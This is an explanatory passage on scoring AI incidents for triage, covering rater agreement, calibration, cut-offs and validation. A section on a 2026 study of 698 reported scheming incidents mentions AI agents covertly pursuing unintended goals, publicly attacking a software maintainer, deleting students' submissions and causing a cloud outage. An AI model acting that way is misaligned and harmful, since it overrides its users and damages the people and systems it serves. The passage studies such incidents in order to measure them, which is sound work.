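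Even professionals with long experience of CVSS can disagree about its items. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023), 196 CVSS users each rated four common flaws or weaknesses. One item asks whether an attack can affect anything beyond the vulnerable component. For each of the five flaws used to test this item, about 60% of people gave one answer and 40% the other. For one very common type of website flaw, only 58% thought that an attack needed some action by the victim, although the official examples make clear that it does.

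Individual raters were also inconsistent over time. When 59 of the participants rated the same flaws again nine months later, 68% changed the severity of at least one. Most users seem to know that scores vary. In the main survey, 85% said CVSS was inconsistent, though 80% still found it useful.

### How item errors reach the total

Suppose a rater answers each of the example score's four items correctly 90% of the time, and mistakes on different items are independent. The chance that all four answers are right is 0.9⁴, or 66%. The total is right slightly more often, about 68% of the time for an incident like the break-in, because opposite mistakes sometimes cancel out.

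If the break-in's correct total is 3, such a rater would send it for same-day review 75% of the time. But a real queue has far more minor incidents than serious ones. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 incidents should score 3, like the break-in, and the other 980 should score 1, like the visa applications. The rater would send about 15 of the serious incidents and about 25 of the minor ones for same-day review, so more than half of the incidents sent would be there by mistake.

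Mistakes on a gate matter more. If ten of the 1,000 incidents involve a death or serious injury, a rater who is right about item D 90% of the time would correctly open the gate for nine of them and wrongly open it for 99 of the other 990. Item D is usually much easier to answer than a 90% accuracy rate implies. An organisation that wanted to add a gate for something vaguer, such as loss of control, would first have to check how accurately people can recognise it.

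Errors in practice aren't independent, because a rater who misunderstands a report may get three items wrong at once. Compared with independent errors at the same rate, more totals are then exactly right, but the wrong ones are further off. With the fitted weights of 1, 2, 3 and 5, a wrong answer on item D changes the total five times as much as one on item A, so the most heavily weighted items need the clearest definitions.

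### What reduces disagreement

The most obvious remedy is to define each answer and give an example. For item A, the guide could state that an organisation counts as affected only if somebody accessed, changed or interrupted its systems or data without permission, and that the AI's developer does not count. The example would be a case like the break-in, with the reasoning explained. Written questions raised agreement in Naranjo and colleagues' own test of their drug-reaction scale. Owiredu-Ashley's scale also rests on properties that can be checked in a log, such as whether anyone can reverse an action, which may be one reason the models' scores agreed so well.

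A definition helps only if people read and understand it. Over 30% of the CVSS users had never consulted the official documentation, and those who used it while scoring answered more accurately. Years of experience made no difference to accuracy. Neither did the official training courses, although only 11 people had taken the course for the current version, which is too few to show much.

Raters are often given practice cases, but whether these improve agreement has been poorly tested. The nurse study attributes its low agreement to a lack of training but did not compare trained and untrained nurses, and the AIVSS study gave everyone the same two practice cases. For *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), two raters sorted a fifth of 156 technical failures by cause, discussed their disagreements and rewrote the rules. After other engineers had labelled the incidents under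 the new rules, a second labelling of 31 incidents gave a kappa of 0.89. That is a good result for four categories of cause, but there is no figure from before the rewrite to compare it with.

Using two raters and an adjudicator should improve accuracy if their mistakes are independent. Suppose each rater is right on 90% of items and an equally accurate third person settles any disagreement. Accuracy per item rises to 97%, and the chance that all four answers are right rises from 66% to 89%. But the third person would have to look at 55% of incidents, so a large organisation might reserve double rating for totals close to a cut-off. The raters should record their answers before they talk, because Geijer and colleagues warn that the more experienced rater may sway the less experienced one in a joint discussion.

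An "unknown" option stops raters from guessing. Jiao and colleagues left 112 incidents, 8.4% of their collection, without a category of individual harm because the reports did not support one. In another of Fox and colleagues' checks, the doctor declined to judge two of ten items, and a comment on one said that the extract did not show the whole note. A forced guess would have hidden this useful information about the form. No study here measured whether the option improves agreement. Excluding unknowns from the calculation can make agreement look better than it is, so a report should also give their number.

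When an answer is unknown, the scorer can give a range. The unknown must not count as zero, for the same reason that it should not on the Naranjo scale. If nobody yet knows whether the break-in's damage is permanent, the break-in scores 2 to 3. That range spans the cut-off for same-day review, so the incident should go into the higher band until somebody finds out.

It also helps to hide the total until the rater has answered every item. One CVSS user admitted picking an answer arbitrarily to force a low score. Raters in the AIVSS study never saw a band, which makes it harder to steer the score this way.

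### Consistent mistakes

Low agreement rules out high accuracy. When two raters give different answers to a yes/no question, one of them is wrong, so if they agree 60% of the time, their average accuracy is at most 80%. But raters can agree often and still be inaccurate, because both may be wrong in the same way.

This difference is especially important when the raters are language models. A model with fixed settings can often be made to give the same answer every time, but that consistency doesn't show that the answer is right. Using models from three companies is a better check, but the three that graded agents' actions still made the same mistake on every escalating chain of harm, so a majority vote among them would have repeated it.

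The instructions given to a model can matter more than which models are used or how many. Fox and colleagues had a model review 1,295 possible errors in medical notes under two sets of instructions, with the evidence and every other setting unchanged. The model confirmed 9.3% of them when told to reject any finding it could defend rejecting, and 79.0% under the lenient instructions. Adding a second model from another company, with a third to break ties, changed the share of notes with a confirmed error by about one percentage point. Repeated runs could agree closely under either set of instructions, and that agreement would not show which set was closer to the truth.

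Human experts can also agree with one another and be wrong. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compares an expert ranking of AI security risks with a ranking based on recorded incidents. The experts ranked prompt injection (hiding instructions in text that a model reads) first, with an uncertainty range of only first to second, but it came twelfth in the incident data. Across the 17 risks that the data could measure, weighted kappa was 0.20, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57. The experts may still be right, because incident records miss attacks that nobody noticed or reported, but their agreement with one another doesn't prove it.

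The only way to tell whether consistent answers are correct is to compare them with the panel's verdicts or another reference standard. Double rating misses mistakes that both raters make, because only disagreements go to an adjudicator. An organisation that uses several models to score incidents should therefore also have people check a random sample of the incidents on which the models agreed.

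## Calibration and the choice of cut-offs

Suppose every rater gives the Hugging Face break-in 6 points under the fitted weights of 1, 2, 3 and 5. The organisation still has to decide whether 6 points warrants a same-day review. The answer depends on how often incidents with 6 points turn out to be emergencies, which nobody can tell from the total alone.

Discrimination is how well a score ranks emergencies above other incidents, and it is measured by the c-statistic. Calibration is how closely the predicted risks match the observed frequencies. If 100 incidents each have a predicted risk of 10%, about ten of them should be emergencies. A score can rank incidents well and still be poorly calibrated. For example, halving every predicted risk doesn't change the c-statistic, because the incidents stay in the same order.

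*Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) gives a medical example. Researchers tested two scores for the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease on two million British patients. The c-statistics were almost identical, at 0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.776 for a version of the Framingham score, but the Framingham version overstated the risk. With the traditional cut-off of 20%, the Framingham version would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, compared with 110 for QRISK2.

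### From points to risks

In the fitted version of the example score, each point adds 0.4 to the log-odds of an emergency. If the intercept is −3.2, the risk is

risk = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(3.2 − 0.4 × total))

Suppose a company estimated that intercept from incidents its own staff reported, and now also wants to score alerts from an automated monitor. Staff mostly report things that already worry them, while the monitor flags anything unusual. An alert is therefore less likely to be an emergency than a staff report with the same four answers, and the right intercept for alerts is −4.2.

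| Total | Example | Risk, staff reports | Risk, monitor alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 4% | 1% |
| 2 | Visa applications | 8% | 3% |
| 3 | | 12% | 5% |
| 4 | | 17% | 7% |
| 5 | Broken leg | 23% | 10% |
| 6 | Hugging Face break-in | 31% | 14% |
| 8 | Hospital death | 50% | 27% |
| 11 | Yes to every item | 77% | 55% |

Lowering the intercept by 1 divides the odds by about 2.7 at every total. The ranking doesn't change, so a test of discrimination would not reveal that the company had used the wrong column.

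Each risk in the table is an average over all incidents with the same total. A panel would almost certainly call the hospital death an emergency, because the dosing system might still be harming patients, but its risk in the table is only 50%. Van Calster and colleagues call it utopian to expect the right risk for every combination of answers.

### Checking the stated risks

Calibration-in-the-large compares the average stated risk with the overall share of emergencies. Suppose the company wrongly uses the staff-report risks for 1,000 monitor alerts. Item A applies to 30% of the alerts, B to 40%, C to 20% and D to 1%, and the items are uncorrelated. The score predicts 91 emergencies, but only 37 occur. The ratio of observed to expected emergencies is 0.41, and the ideal is 1. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* recommends reporting this ratio with a confidence interval, ideally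 for important subgroups too.

The calibration slope shows whether the risks are spread out correctly. An analyst fits the model

ln(odds of an emergency) = a + b × (log-odds that the score stated)

where b is the slope and should be 1. A slope below 1 means that the high risks are too high and the low ones too low, which is what overfitting usually produces. With a = −1.2 and b = 0.5, for example, incidents with a stated risk of 4% are emergencies 6% of the time, and those with a stated risk of 50% are emergencies only 23% of the time. In effect, each point is worth 0.2 instead of 0.4.

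Predicted risks can be wrong even when the calibration slope is perfect. The slope for the monitor alerts is exactly 1, but the score predicts more than twice as many emergencies as occur. *Use and misuse of the calibration slope* (Stevens and Poppe, 2020) reviewed 33 validation papers and found that 17 used the slope as their only measure of calibration.

A calibration plot has the stated risk on the horizontal axis and the observed share of emergencies on the vertical axis. If the stated risks are right, the curve follows the diagonal. The curve for the monitor alerts would run below the diagonal, at 10% where the stated risk was 23% and at 27% where it was 50%. A plot can also show errors that the summary figures miss, such as risks that are right at both ends and wrong in the middle. But it needs a lot of data. Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 cases with the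 outcome and 200 without. The company would have to investigate about 5,400 alerts to find 200 emergencies.

Both guides advise against the older Hosmer–Lemeshow test, which sorts cases into risk groups and produces a p-value. The groups are arbitrary, and the p-value doesn't show how wrong the predicted risks are or in which direction.

### Recalibration

Recalibration changes the table that turns totals into risks but keeps the same questions and points. The simplest version keeps the slope at 1 and shifts the intercept until the expected number of emergencies equals the observed number. For the monitor alerts, the shift is −1. Multiplying every risk by 0.41 would also correct the average, but it would give a risk of 20% for a total of 8 instead of the correct 27%.

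If the slope is also wrong, the analyst can re-estimate the intercept and slope together. Refitting every weight is the most thorough fix but needs the most data.

The direction of the error can be hard to guess. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model for narrowed heart arteries that researchers built on 5,677 patients, 31% of whom had the disease. The model overstated the risk in Innsbruck, even though the disease was more common there (44% of 4,888 patients). Its calibration intercept was −1.04 and its calibration slope was only 0.63. Refitting the coefficients improved the calibration.

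A few hundred investigated incidents are enough for a rough correction of the intercept but not of the slope. According to *Estimation of required sample size for external validation of risk models*, the variance of the estimated shift is approximately

1 ÷ (n × average of p(1 − p))

where n is the number of cases and p is each case's risk. The average for the monitor alerts is 0.0345. With 200 investigated alerts, about seven of them emergencies, the 95% interval for the shift runs from about −1.75 to −0.25. The corresponding interval for the slope runs from about 0.1 to 1.9, so the company should leave the slope alone.

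### A cut-off from costs

Once the risks are right, the cut-off depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose a missed emergency is seven times as bad as a false alarm. For an incident with risk t, escalating it to a same-day review has an expected cost of 1 × (1 − t), because the review is wasted if there is no emergency. Leaving it has an expected cost of 7 × t. These are equal when

1 − t = 7t, so t = 1/8, or 12.5%

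The company should escalate anything riskier than that. For staff reports, 3 points means a risk of 11.9% and 4 points means 16.8%, so the cut-off is 4. For monitor alerts, 5 points means a risk of 10.0% and 6 points means 14.2%, so the cut-off is 6. The break-in qualifies for escalation whether it comes from a staff report or a monitor alert. The broken leg qualifies only if it comes from a staff report, unless the company has a gate for injuries.

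The "seven" should reflect how much worse it is to miss an emergency than to catch it, because some harm happens even if reviewers respond the same day. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* (Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues, 2019) makes this adjustment for suspected ovarian cancer. It rates the harm of a missed cancer at 95, a treated cancer at 15 and unnecessary surgery at 5, based on rough percentages of women who would die or become severely ill. Finding and treating a cancer therefore avoids 80 units of harm, so the cut-off is 5 ÷ (5 + 80), or about 6%.

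Nobody has comparable figures for AI incidents. Wynants and colleagues suggest asking people how many false alarms they would tolerate to find one true case, then checking the score over the whole range of reasonable answers.

| False alarms worth accepting to catch one emergency | Risk at the cut-off | Cut-off, staff reports | Cut-off, monitor alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 8 | 11 |
| 3 | 25% | 6 | 8 |
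| 7 | 12.5% | 4 | 6 |
| 19 | 5% | 1 | 4 |

Two managers who disagree over whether the answer is three or seven would set cut-offs two points apart, as large a difference as using the wrong intercept makes. A score with three bands needs a second cut-off, chosen by separately weighing the harm from its false alarms against the harm from missed incidents. A review within the week interrupts less work than a same-day one, so its false alarms do less harm and its cut-off should be lower.

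### Net benefit

Net benefit puts the emergencies caught and the false alarms on one scale:

net benefit = emergencies caught − false alarms × t ÷ (1 − t)

Researchers usually divide the result by the number of cases. At a t of 12.5%, each false alarm counts as a seventh of an emergency. The table shows the results for 1,000 staff reports with the same mix of answers as the monitor alerts. The counts are rounded.

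| Cut-off | Escalated | Emergencies caught | False alarms | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (everything) | 1,000 | 91 | 909 | −39.0 |
| 3 | 303 | 51 | 252 | 15.3 |
| 4 | 125 | 30 | 95 | 16.4 |
| 5 | 89 | 24 | 65 | 14.7 |
| 6 | 30 | 10 | 20 | 7.5 |

A cut-off of 4 is best, as the cost calculation implied, but 3 and 5 are almost as good. The number of reviews varies far more, from 89 to 303.

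Even the best cut-off misses 61 of the 91 emergencies. These 61 are among 875 low-scoring incidents, and catching them all would produce about 13 false alarms for each additional emergency caught. Changing the cut-off can't fix this, because the four items don't separate emergencies from other incidents well enough.

Poor calibration can make a useful score harmful. If the company kept the cut-off of 4 for monitor alerts, it would escalate 125 of every 1,000 and find about 13 emergencies. The net benefit would be −2.6, which is worse than escalating nothing. The correct cut-off of 6 would give a net benefit of 1.4.

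Because people disagree about how to weigh missed incidents against unnecessary escalations, Wynants and colleagues recommend plotting net benefit over a range of values of the threshold t. This plot, called a decision curve, usually includes lines for escalating every incident and for escalating none.

When missed emergencies are much worse than false alarms, most alarms will be false even if the cut-off is right. In the example, 95 of the 125 escalated staff reports are not emergencies. *Development and external validation of an interpretable machine learning model* similarly reports that nearly 70% of the neurological intensive care patients its model classed as high risk survived, and it warns against using that threshold to limit treatment. A high total for an AI incident should likewise lead to a response that does little damage if the alarm is false, such as a review, and not directly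 to a public accusation.

### Cut-offs that look best in the data

If a designer lets a computer pick the cut-off with the fewest mistakes on past incidents, a missed emergency and a false alarm count as equally bad. For staff reports, the cut-off would be 8 points. The company would then escalate three incidents in 1,000 and catch two of the 91 emergencies.

The same problem appears in Wynants and colleagues' data on the ovarian cancer model, which has much better discrimination. A threshold of 31% gives the fewest mistakes. Among 1,000 women like those in the study, of whom 410 have cancer, it would miss about 49 cancers and cause about 89 false alarms. The 6% threshold would miss about eight cancers and cause about 230 false alarms.

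Choosing the cut-off with the highest net benefit weighs missed emergencies against unnecessary escalations, but chance still affects the result. In a sample of 100 staff reports, about 18 score exactly 3, and on average about two of those are emergencies. With two emergencies, a cut-off of 4 has a higher net benefit than a cut-off of 3, but one more emergency would reverse that, and switching to 3 would raise the number of escalated incidents from about 12 to 30. Chance alone would produce three or more emergencies at that score in over a third of such samples. A cut-off chosen this way would be overfitted to those 100 reports, just as fitted weights can be.

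Round numbers are another poor basis for a cut-off. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* notes that two intensive care scores, APACHE II and SOFA, share a threshold of 3.5 mg/dL for creatinine, a waste product the kidneys remove from the blood. Memorable thresholds make rules easier to follow but can leave out patients who would have benefited from treatment. For staff reports, a cut-off of 5, chosen because it is round, would miss six emergencies per 1,000 incidents that the cut-off of 4 would catch.

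### When reviewers run out of time

The calculation from costs assumes that the team has time for every review. Suppose 1,000 staff reports arrive each month and the team can do 60 same-day reviews. A cut-off of 4 would send the team 125 reports. It could review all 30 reports with 6 or more points, but only about half of the 59 with exactly 5.

Incidents with 5 points have a 23% risk of being emergencies, so leaving them unreviewed amounts to treating a missed emergency as only 3.3 times as bad as a false alarm. If the managers believe it is seven times as bad, they have too few reviewers. They can estimate what more staff would achieve, since nearly one in four extra reviews of these incidents would find an emergency.

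Wynants and colleagues also note that a false alarm does more harm at a hospital with a long waiting list, because it delays treatment for someone who needs it. A busy incident team could reasonably raise its cut-off for the same reason.

With a fixed cut-off, the workload also rises and falls with the number of reports, which can change quickly. The Loss of Control Observatory, a British project that collects public reports of AI systems disobeying or deceiving people, recorded more than 300 incidents in July 2026, almost twice as many as in June, according to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high as researchers warn* (2026). A team could instead review the 60 highest-scoring incidents every month, whatever their scores. This requires good discrimination but no calibration. But the team would spend time on trivial cases in a quiet month and miss emergencies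 in a busy one without noticing. If it also records the stated risk for each incident, managers can at least estimate how many emergencies are going unreviewed.

### 698 scheming incidents

The observatory belongs to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a research organisation in London. In *Scheming in the wild* (2026), its researchers Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs looked for real cases of scheming, which they define as an AI system covertly pursuing goals that its users or developers did not intend. They also included related behaviour, such as openly ignoring an instruction.

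The researchers collected 3.39 million posts from the social network X, dated between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026. Each post mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting misbehaviour or alarm, and included an image or a link to a chatbot conversation. A cheap language model removed clearly irrelevant posts, leaving 183,420. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, then rated each post from 0 to 9, and 895 scored 5 or more. After merging posts about the same event, they had 698 incidents.

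The rating is a single overall judgement of how strong and credible the evidence is, not a sum of items. A 3 means an ordinary error is at least as plausible as scheming. A 5 means the post contains clear evidence and scheming is the more likely explanation, but the evidence is partial, the behaviour is minor or there are doubts about credibility. A 7 requires strong, verifiable evidence of behaviour that involves several steps or notable concealment. The scale mostly measures strength of evidence, but the upper levels also depend on how serious the behaviour was.

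The model rated harm separately. The only incident to score 8 was one in which a coding agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work. Other incidents did more measurable damage. One agent deleted a system holding two and a half years of students' submissions, and another caused a 13-hour outage at Amazon's cloud business. Shaffer Shane and colleagues note that poor understanding of instructions might explain the more damaging cases better than scheming does. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue of 44 cases, gives the behaviour itself two ratings, one for how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task and one for how much it concealed.

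To test the ratings, two experts scored 52 posts, with a weighted kappa of 0.70 between them. Nine models then rated the same posts three times each. Claude Opus 4.6 came closest to the experts' consensus, at 0.77, and its ratings varied least between runs. Averaging two models' ratings didn't improve on Claude Opus 4.6 alone.

These figures provide little evidence about the cut-off. The researchers chose the 52 posts to include both examples of each behaviour and irrelevant posts, and these are easier to tell apart than borderline posts. They also used quadratic weights, under which a one-point gap on this scale counts as only 1/81 of a full disagreement. A model could give 4 to many posts that the experts gave 5 without lowering kappa much, but all of them would drop out of the count. An average of two people's scores also contains less random error than one person's, so the 0.77 doesn't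 show that the model is a better rater than an expert.

Most incidents only just reached the cut-off.

| Cut-off | Incidents remaining |
|---|---|
| 5 (as published) | 698 |
| 6 | 182 |
| 7 | 30 |
| 8 | 1 |

With 516 incidents scoring exactly 5, raising the cut-off by one point would remove 74% of them.

### The 4.9-fold rise

The study's best-known result is that monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first 32 days to 319 in the last 32. The number of posts that passed the first filter rose only 1.7-fold, and the number of negative posts about AI rose 1.3-fold, so more talk about AI doesn't explain the rise. A change of scorer doesn't explain it either, because the same model rated posts from the whole period.

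The published scores aren't broken down by month, so nobody outside the project can recalculate the rise for a cut-off of 6. If 74% of incidents scored exactly 5 in every month, about 17 would score 6 or more in the first month and 83 in the last. The rise would still be 4.9-fold, but with counts this small, the 95% interval from chance alone would be roughly 2.9 to 8.2. The share scoring exactly 5 could also have changed. If 25 incidents in the first month and 60 in the last scored 6 or more, the rise would be only 2.4-fold. If the share scoring 6 or more had grown instead, the rise would exceed 4.9-fold.

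Because so many incidents score near the cut-off, the number counted is also sensitive to small changes in what people post. There were 3.4 times as many incidents at 5 as at 6. If the same ratio held one step lower, about 1,750 incidents would have scored 4. Clearer screenshots that raised a tenth of those to 5 would add 175 incidents to the count, even if AI systems behaved as before. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that the rise could reflect better evidence, more reporting or wider use of AI agents, as well as a growing tendency to scheme.

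The study's own prompt to the model supports a higher cut-off for measuring trends. It describes scores of 7 to 9 as the ones that should reliably indicate a trend over time, but only 30 of the 698 incidents scored that high.

Later counts have not risen steadily either. IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), a Chinese news report on the observatory, gives 158 incidents for June, or about five a day. That was down from a peak daily average of 10.5 in March, and the average then rose to 11.3 in the 30 days to 7 August.

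The researchers took precautions against inflated scores. The prompt told the model to choose the lower score when unsure, to assume an ordinary error if in doubt, and to give 0 to any post without a transcript. It also told the model to mark down jokes, advertising and behaviour that users had deliberately provoked. The researchers excluded experiments and checked by hand the events that had attracted several posts, one of which had 112 posts. They accept that some reports may still be fake or exaggerated, and compare the collection to Britain's Yellow Card scheme, which lets patients report suspected side effects of medicines themselves.

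They also say that the scores are relative signals for deciding what to investigate first, not absolute measures of severity or likelihood. For that purpose, having many incidents at 5 matters little, because an investigator can start with the 30 highest and work down. The cut-off matters much more when the number of incidents above it is used as a statistic.

### Calibration without an observed outcome

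Checking calibration means comparing predicted risks with actual outcomes. This can't be done for the scheming ratings, because they don't include predicted risks and there is no record of which incidents were genuine. The agreement figures don't measure how often a post that scores 5 documents real scheming, so they can't be used instead.

An audit could supply the missing outcome. Investigators would take a random sample at each score, including 4, ask the users for full logs, and decide without seeing the score whether each case was genuine. Suppose they confirmed 50% of the incidents at 5, 75% of those at 6 and 90% of those at 7 or above. About 399 of the 698 incidents would then be genuine. Analysts could add up these probabilities instead of counting everything above a cut-off, so an incident that moved from 4 to 5 would change the total only slightly.

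The audit would have to cover different months separately. If 60% of the first month's incidents were genuine but only 40% of the last month's, the number of genuine incidents would have risen from 39 to about 128, a 3.3-fold increase instead of a 4.9-fold one.

An easier check is to have the model rate the same set of old posts every month. A change in those ratings would show that the model had drifted, though stable ratings could still be wrong.

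The example score can be checked against the panel's verdicts, but panels differ in how readily they call an incident an emergency. If one panel calls 30% of incidents emergencies and another calls 10% of the same incidents emergencies, no single intercept can make the stated risks accurate for both. A stated risk of 31% for the break-in means that this panel calls about 31 of every 100 such incidents emergencies. An organisation that adopts another's score should have its own panel judge a random sample of incidents before it relies on the stated risks.

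## Testing a score on incidents it was not built on

Suppose a company has fitted the weights of 1, 2, 3 and 5 to 401 investigated incidents, and the totals rank those incidents with a c-statistic of 0.72. Overfitting has probably made that figure too high. The company can correct the figure by reusing the 401 incidents more carefully, or test the score on incidents that were not used to build it.

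### Resampling and new incidents

The usual way to reuse the data is bootstrapping. A computer draws 401 incidents at random from the original 401, putting each one back before the next draw, so some appear several times and about 37% don't appear at all. It builds a new score from this sample, repeating every step the designers took, and measures how well that score does on the sample and on the original incidents. The difference between the two results is called the optimism. After several hundred repetitions, the designers subtract the average optimism from the c-statistic of their original score. If the average is 0.03, a c-statistic of 0.72 is corrected to 0.69.

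Cross-validation similarly divides the incidents into, say, ten groups, builds a score on nine of them and tests it on the tenth, then repeats this until each group has been the test group once.

In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) recommend these methods over randomly splitting the data into one part for building and one for testing. A split leaves fewer cases for both, and researchers can repeat it until they like the result. To show how misleading an uncorrected figure can be, they used four useful items and ten that were pure noise to predict deaths among 20,207 injured patients. The c-statistic was 0.815 when they used all the patients, but ranged from 0.7 to just under 1 in small samples.

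Resampling detects overfitting but little else, because every sample contains the same company's systems, the same reporters and the same panel's verdicts. External validation applies the unchanged score to incidents from elsewhere.

| Test | Incidents scored | What a poor result may reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling | The original 401, redrawn | Weights that fit chance patterns |
| Later period | The same company's reports from the following months | Changes in the AI systems, the reporters or the raters |
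| Another database | Incidents that somebody else collected | Dependence on who reports and how much they write |
| Another jurisdiction | Reports to a regulator abroad | Different legal definitions, or a panel with different standards |

If several companies pooled their incidents, they could build the score on the data from all but one company, test it on the company left out, and repeat this until each company had been left out once. Collins and colleagues call this internal-external cross-validation. It shows how much performance varies between companies, and they can still build the final score on all the data.

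### What happened to hospital scores

Early warning scores are probably the closest medical equivalent of incident triage. A nurse measures a patient's breathing, heart rate, temperature and so on, gives points for abnormal values and calls for help if the total is high. Hospitals use these scores hundreds of millions of times a year, according to *Early warning scores for detecting deterioration in adult hospital patients* (Gerry, Bonnici and colleagues, 2020). The review covered 95 studies that had built or tested such scores and rated every study at high risk of bias.

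Of the 84 studies that tested a score on new patients, 82% measured discrimination, but fewer than one in five checked calibration. None of the 95 studies measured net benefit. A quarter of the studies that tested scores included fewer than 35 patients who died or deteriorated. In 18 papers, researchers built a new score and used the same data to test another team's score, which unfairly favors the new score in any comparison. Eight scores had no external test.

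A high risk of bias means that the studies can't show whether the scores work well or fail. British hospitals have to use this type of score, yet it has been poorly tested, which suggests that wide adoption doesn't lead to good testing by itself.

Performance often drops in better tests. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) cites a study of 104 models for cardiovascular disease. Their median c-statistic was 0.76 in the data used to build them and 0.64 in new data. Since 0.5 is chance, the models lost nearly half of their advantage over guessing. About a third of the drop arose because the new patients were more alike and so harder for any model to rank.

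Calibration is usually less stable. One model for deaths from COVID-19 had an average c-statistic of 0.77 across 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. But the ratio of observed to predicted deaths varied so much that, in a new hospital, it could plausibly be from 0.23 to 1.89. The model might predict more than four times as many deaths as occur, or only about half as many.

Time has a similar effect. EuroSCORE predicts deaths after heart surgery. In Britain and Ireland in 2001, it predicted that 5.6% of patients would die, but only 4.1% did. By 2011, it predicted 7.6%, but only 2.8% died. Its c-statistic, which measures discrimination, showed no steady decline over those ten years, so a hospital that checked only discrimination would have missed the growing overprediction.

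Van Calster and colleagues argue that no model is ever validated once and for all, because patients differ between places, measurement methods vary, and both change over time. A single test shows only how a model performed in one place at one time, though they accept that good results from tens of varied places would still be reassuring. Readers therefore learn little from the word "validated" unless they are also told where, when and on whom the model was tested.

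A model for detecting hip fractures on X-rays had a c-statistic of 0.78. When researchers compared patients who were similar in age, sex and other personal details, and whose scans came from similar machines with similar priority, it fell to 0.52, barely better than chance. The model had apparently learned which patients hospitals scan urgently. A model that rates AI incidents could likewise learn that reports from the security team tend to be serious.

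### TRIPOD+AI and PROBAST+AI

Medical researchers have two checklists for such studies. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists 27 items that a paper should report. These include how the researchers defined the outcome, chose the sample size and handled missing data, whether the people who judged the outcome were blind to the predictors, and the full formula. Researchers must also report performance with confidence intervals and say where readers can find the protocol and registration, or state that there were none.

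TRIPOD+AI covers reporting, so a paper can comply with it fully and still describe a bad study. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) is for judging quality. It has 16 questions about how researchers built a model and 18 about how they tested it. The questions include whether the predictors would be available when people use the model, and whether cases from the building data leaked into the test data.

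Both checklists are for healthcare, but little in them depends on medicine. The registration item matters particularly for a company that tests its own score. Suppose the true c-statistic is 0.69 and the company runs five tests, each with 25 emergencies and 250 other incidents. By chance alone, the best of the five results will be about 0.76 on average. If the company publishes only that one, readers will think the score is much better than it is. Van Calster and colleagues warn that journals can make such selective reporting worse by demanding an external validation in every paper about a new model, which rewards researchers for finding one favourable setting.

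### Why AI incidents are a hard case

Every record that *When AI Fails, What's Next?* took from the three main public databases, the obvious source of new incidents, is based on a published news article. *Whose Risks Count?* merged the same three databases into 9,001 incidents and matched 1,901 of them to the securities filings of the companies involved. The companies had reported fewer than 2% of those 1,901.

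This selection can change a test result even if the score is sound. With the risks stated for staff reports, the example score has a c-statistic of 0.69 across the whole queue. If newspapers covered only incidents with 3 or more points, the c-statistic for the covered incidents would be 0.63, because they are more alike. Press attention also changes over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes that public interest in AI increases the number of reports, while individual incidents may get less coverage as AI becomes routine. A company should therefore test its score on the queue it has to sort, and treat results from a public archive as a separate finding.

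AI systems also change faster than heart surgery. Matias and Zhang report that Meta's agent system Muse, released in September 2026, quickly reached more than four million users. A score built on the previous year's chatbot complaints would have drawn on few incidents like those such agents cause. The rater can also change, since the MIT AI Risk Initiative plans to re-rate the entire AI Incident Database with a new model and new instructions. Comparing old and new ratings would then partly measure the change of rater. The remedy is to repeat the test every few months on recent incidents and recalibrate the score when the stated risks drift.

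Reports are often incomplete at triage. Paeth and colleagues consider uncertainty about the cause, extent of harm and severity unavoidable in incident reporting, and *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that public databases mostly hold high-level information. Hindsight can distort a test, because anyone who scores the Hugging Face break-in today knows what METR found, which the first person to open a report in July did not know. A score that works on complete reports may fail on initial ones, so organisations need to save each report exactly as it arrived.

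Duplicates can cause a score to be tested partly on cases it was built on. This would happen if ten of the 20 visa applications were used to build the score and the other ten to test it. Editors of the AI Incident Database link new reports to existing incidents by hand, which *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) says may introduce inconsistencies. For *Whose Risks Count?*, a language model grouped the records and was told to keep them separate when unsure, because a wrong merge erases an incident while a missed one leaves a duplicate. That rule is sensible for counting incidents, but for testing a score it is safer to group all records that might belong to the same case and put the whole group in either the building data or the test data.

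### The misses that nobody investigates

The biggest difficulty is that organisations mostly investigate incidents that already look serious. At a cut-off of 4, the example score escalates 125 of 1,000 staff reports, including only 30 of the 91 emergencies. If the company investigates only those 125 reports, it will not record the other 61 as emergencies, so the score will appear to miss none.

Medical statisticians call this verification bias. The company can correct for it by investigating a random sample of the 875 low-scoring reports. If it investigates 100 and finds seven emergencies, it can estimate about 61 among all 875, with a 95% interval of about 25 to 121. The score therefore catches between about 20% and 55% of all emergencies. This range is wide, but it excludes the 100% in the company's records.

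The sample of low-scoring incidents has to be random. If staff choose the ones that look odd to them, they will find more emergencies per investigation, but nobody can then calculate how many remain.

Using the score can also distort later tests of it. Van Calster and colleagues point out that if a model leads doctors to treat high-risk patients, some of the predicted deaths won't happen, and the model will look wrong because it helped prevent them. The panel's verdict partly avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on what happened afterwards.

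### AI incident scores tested so far

No published study appears to have frozen a severity score for AI incidents, applied it to first reports and compared the results with blind verdicts or later outcomes. The existing studies, including the one on OWASP's score for AI agents, mostly examine whether raters agree with each other.

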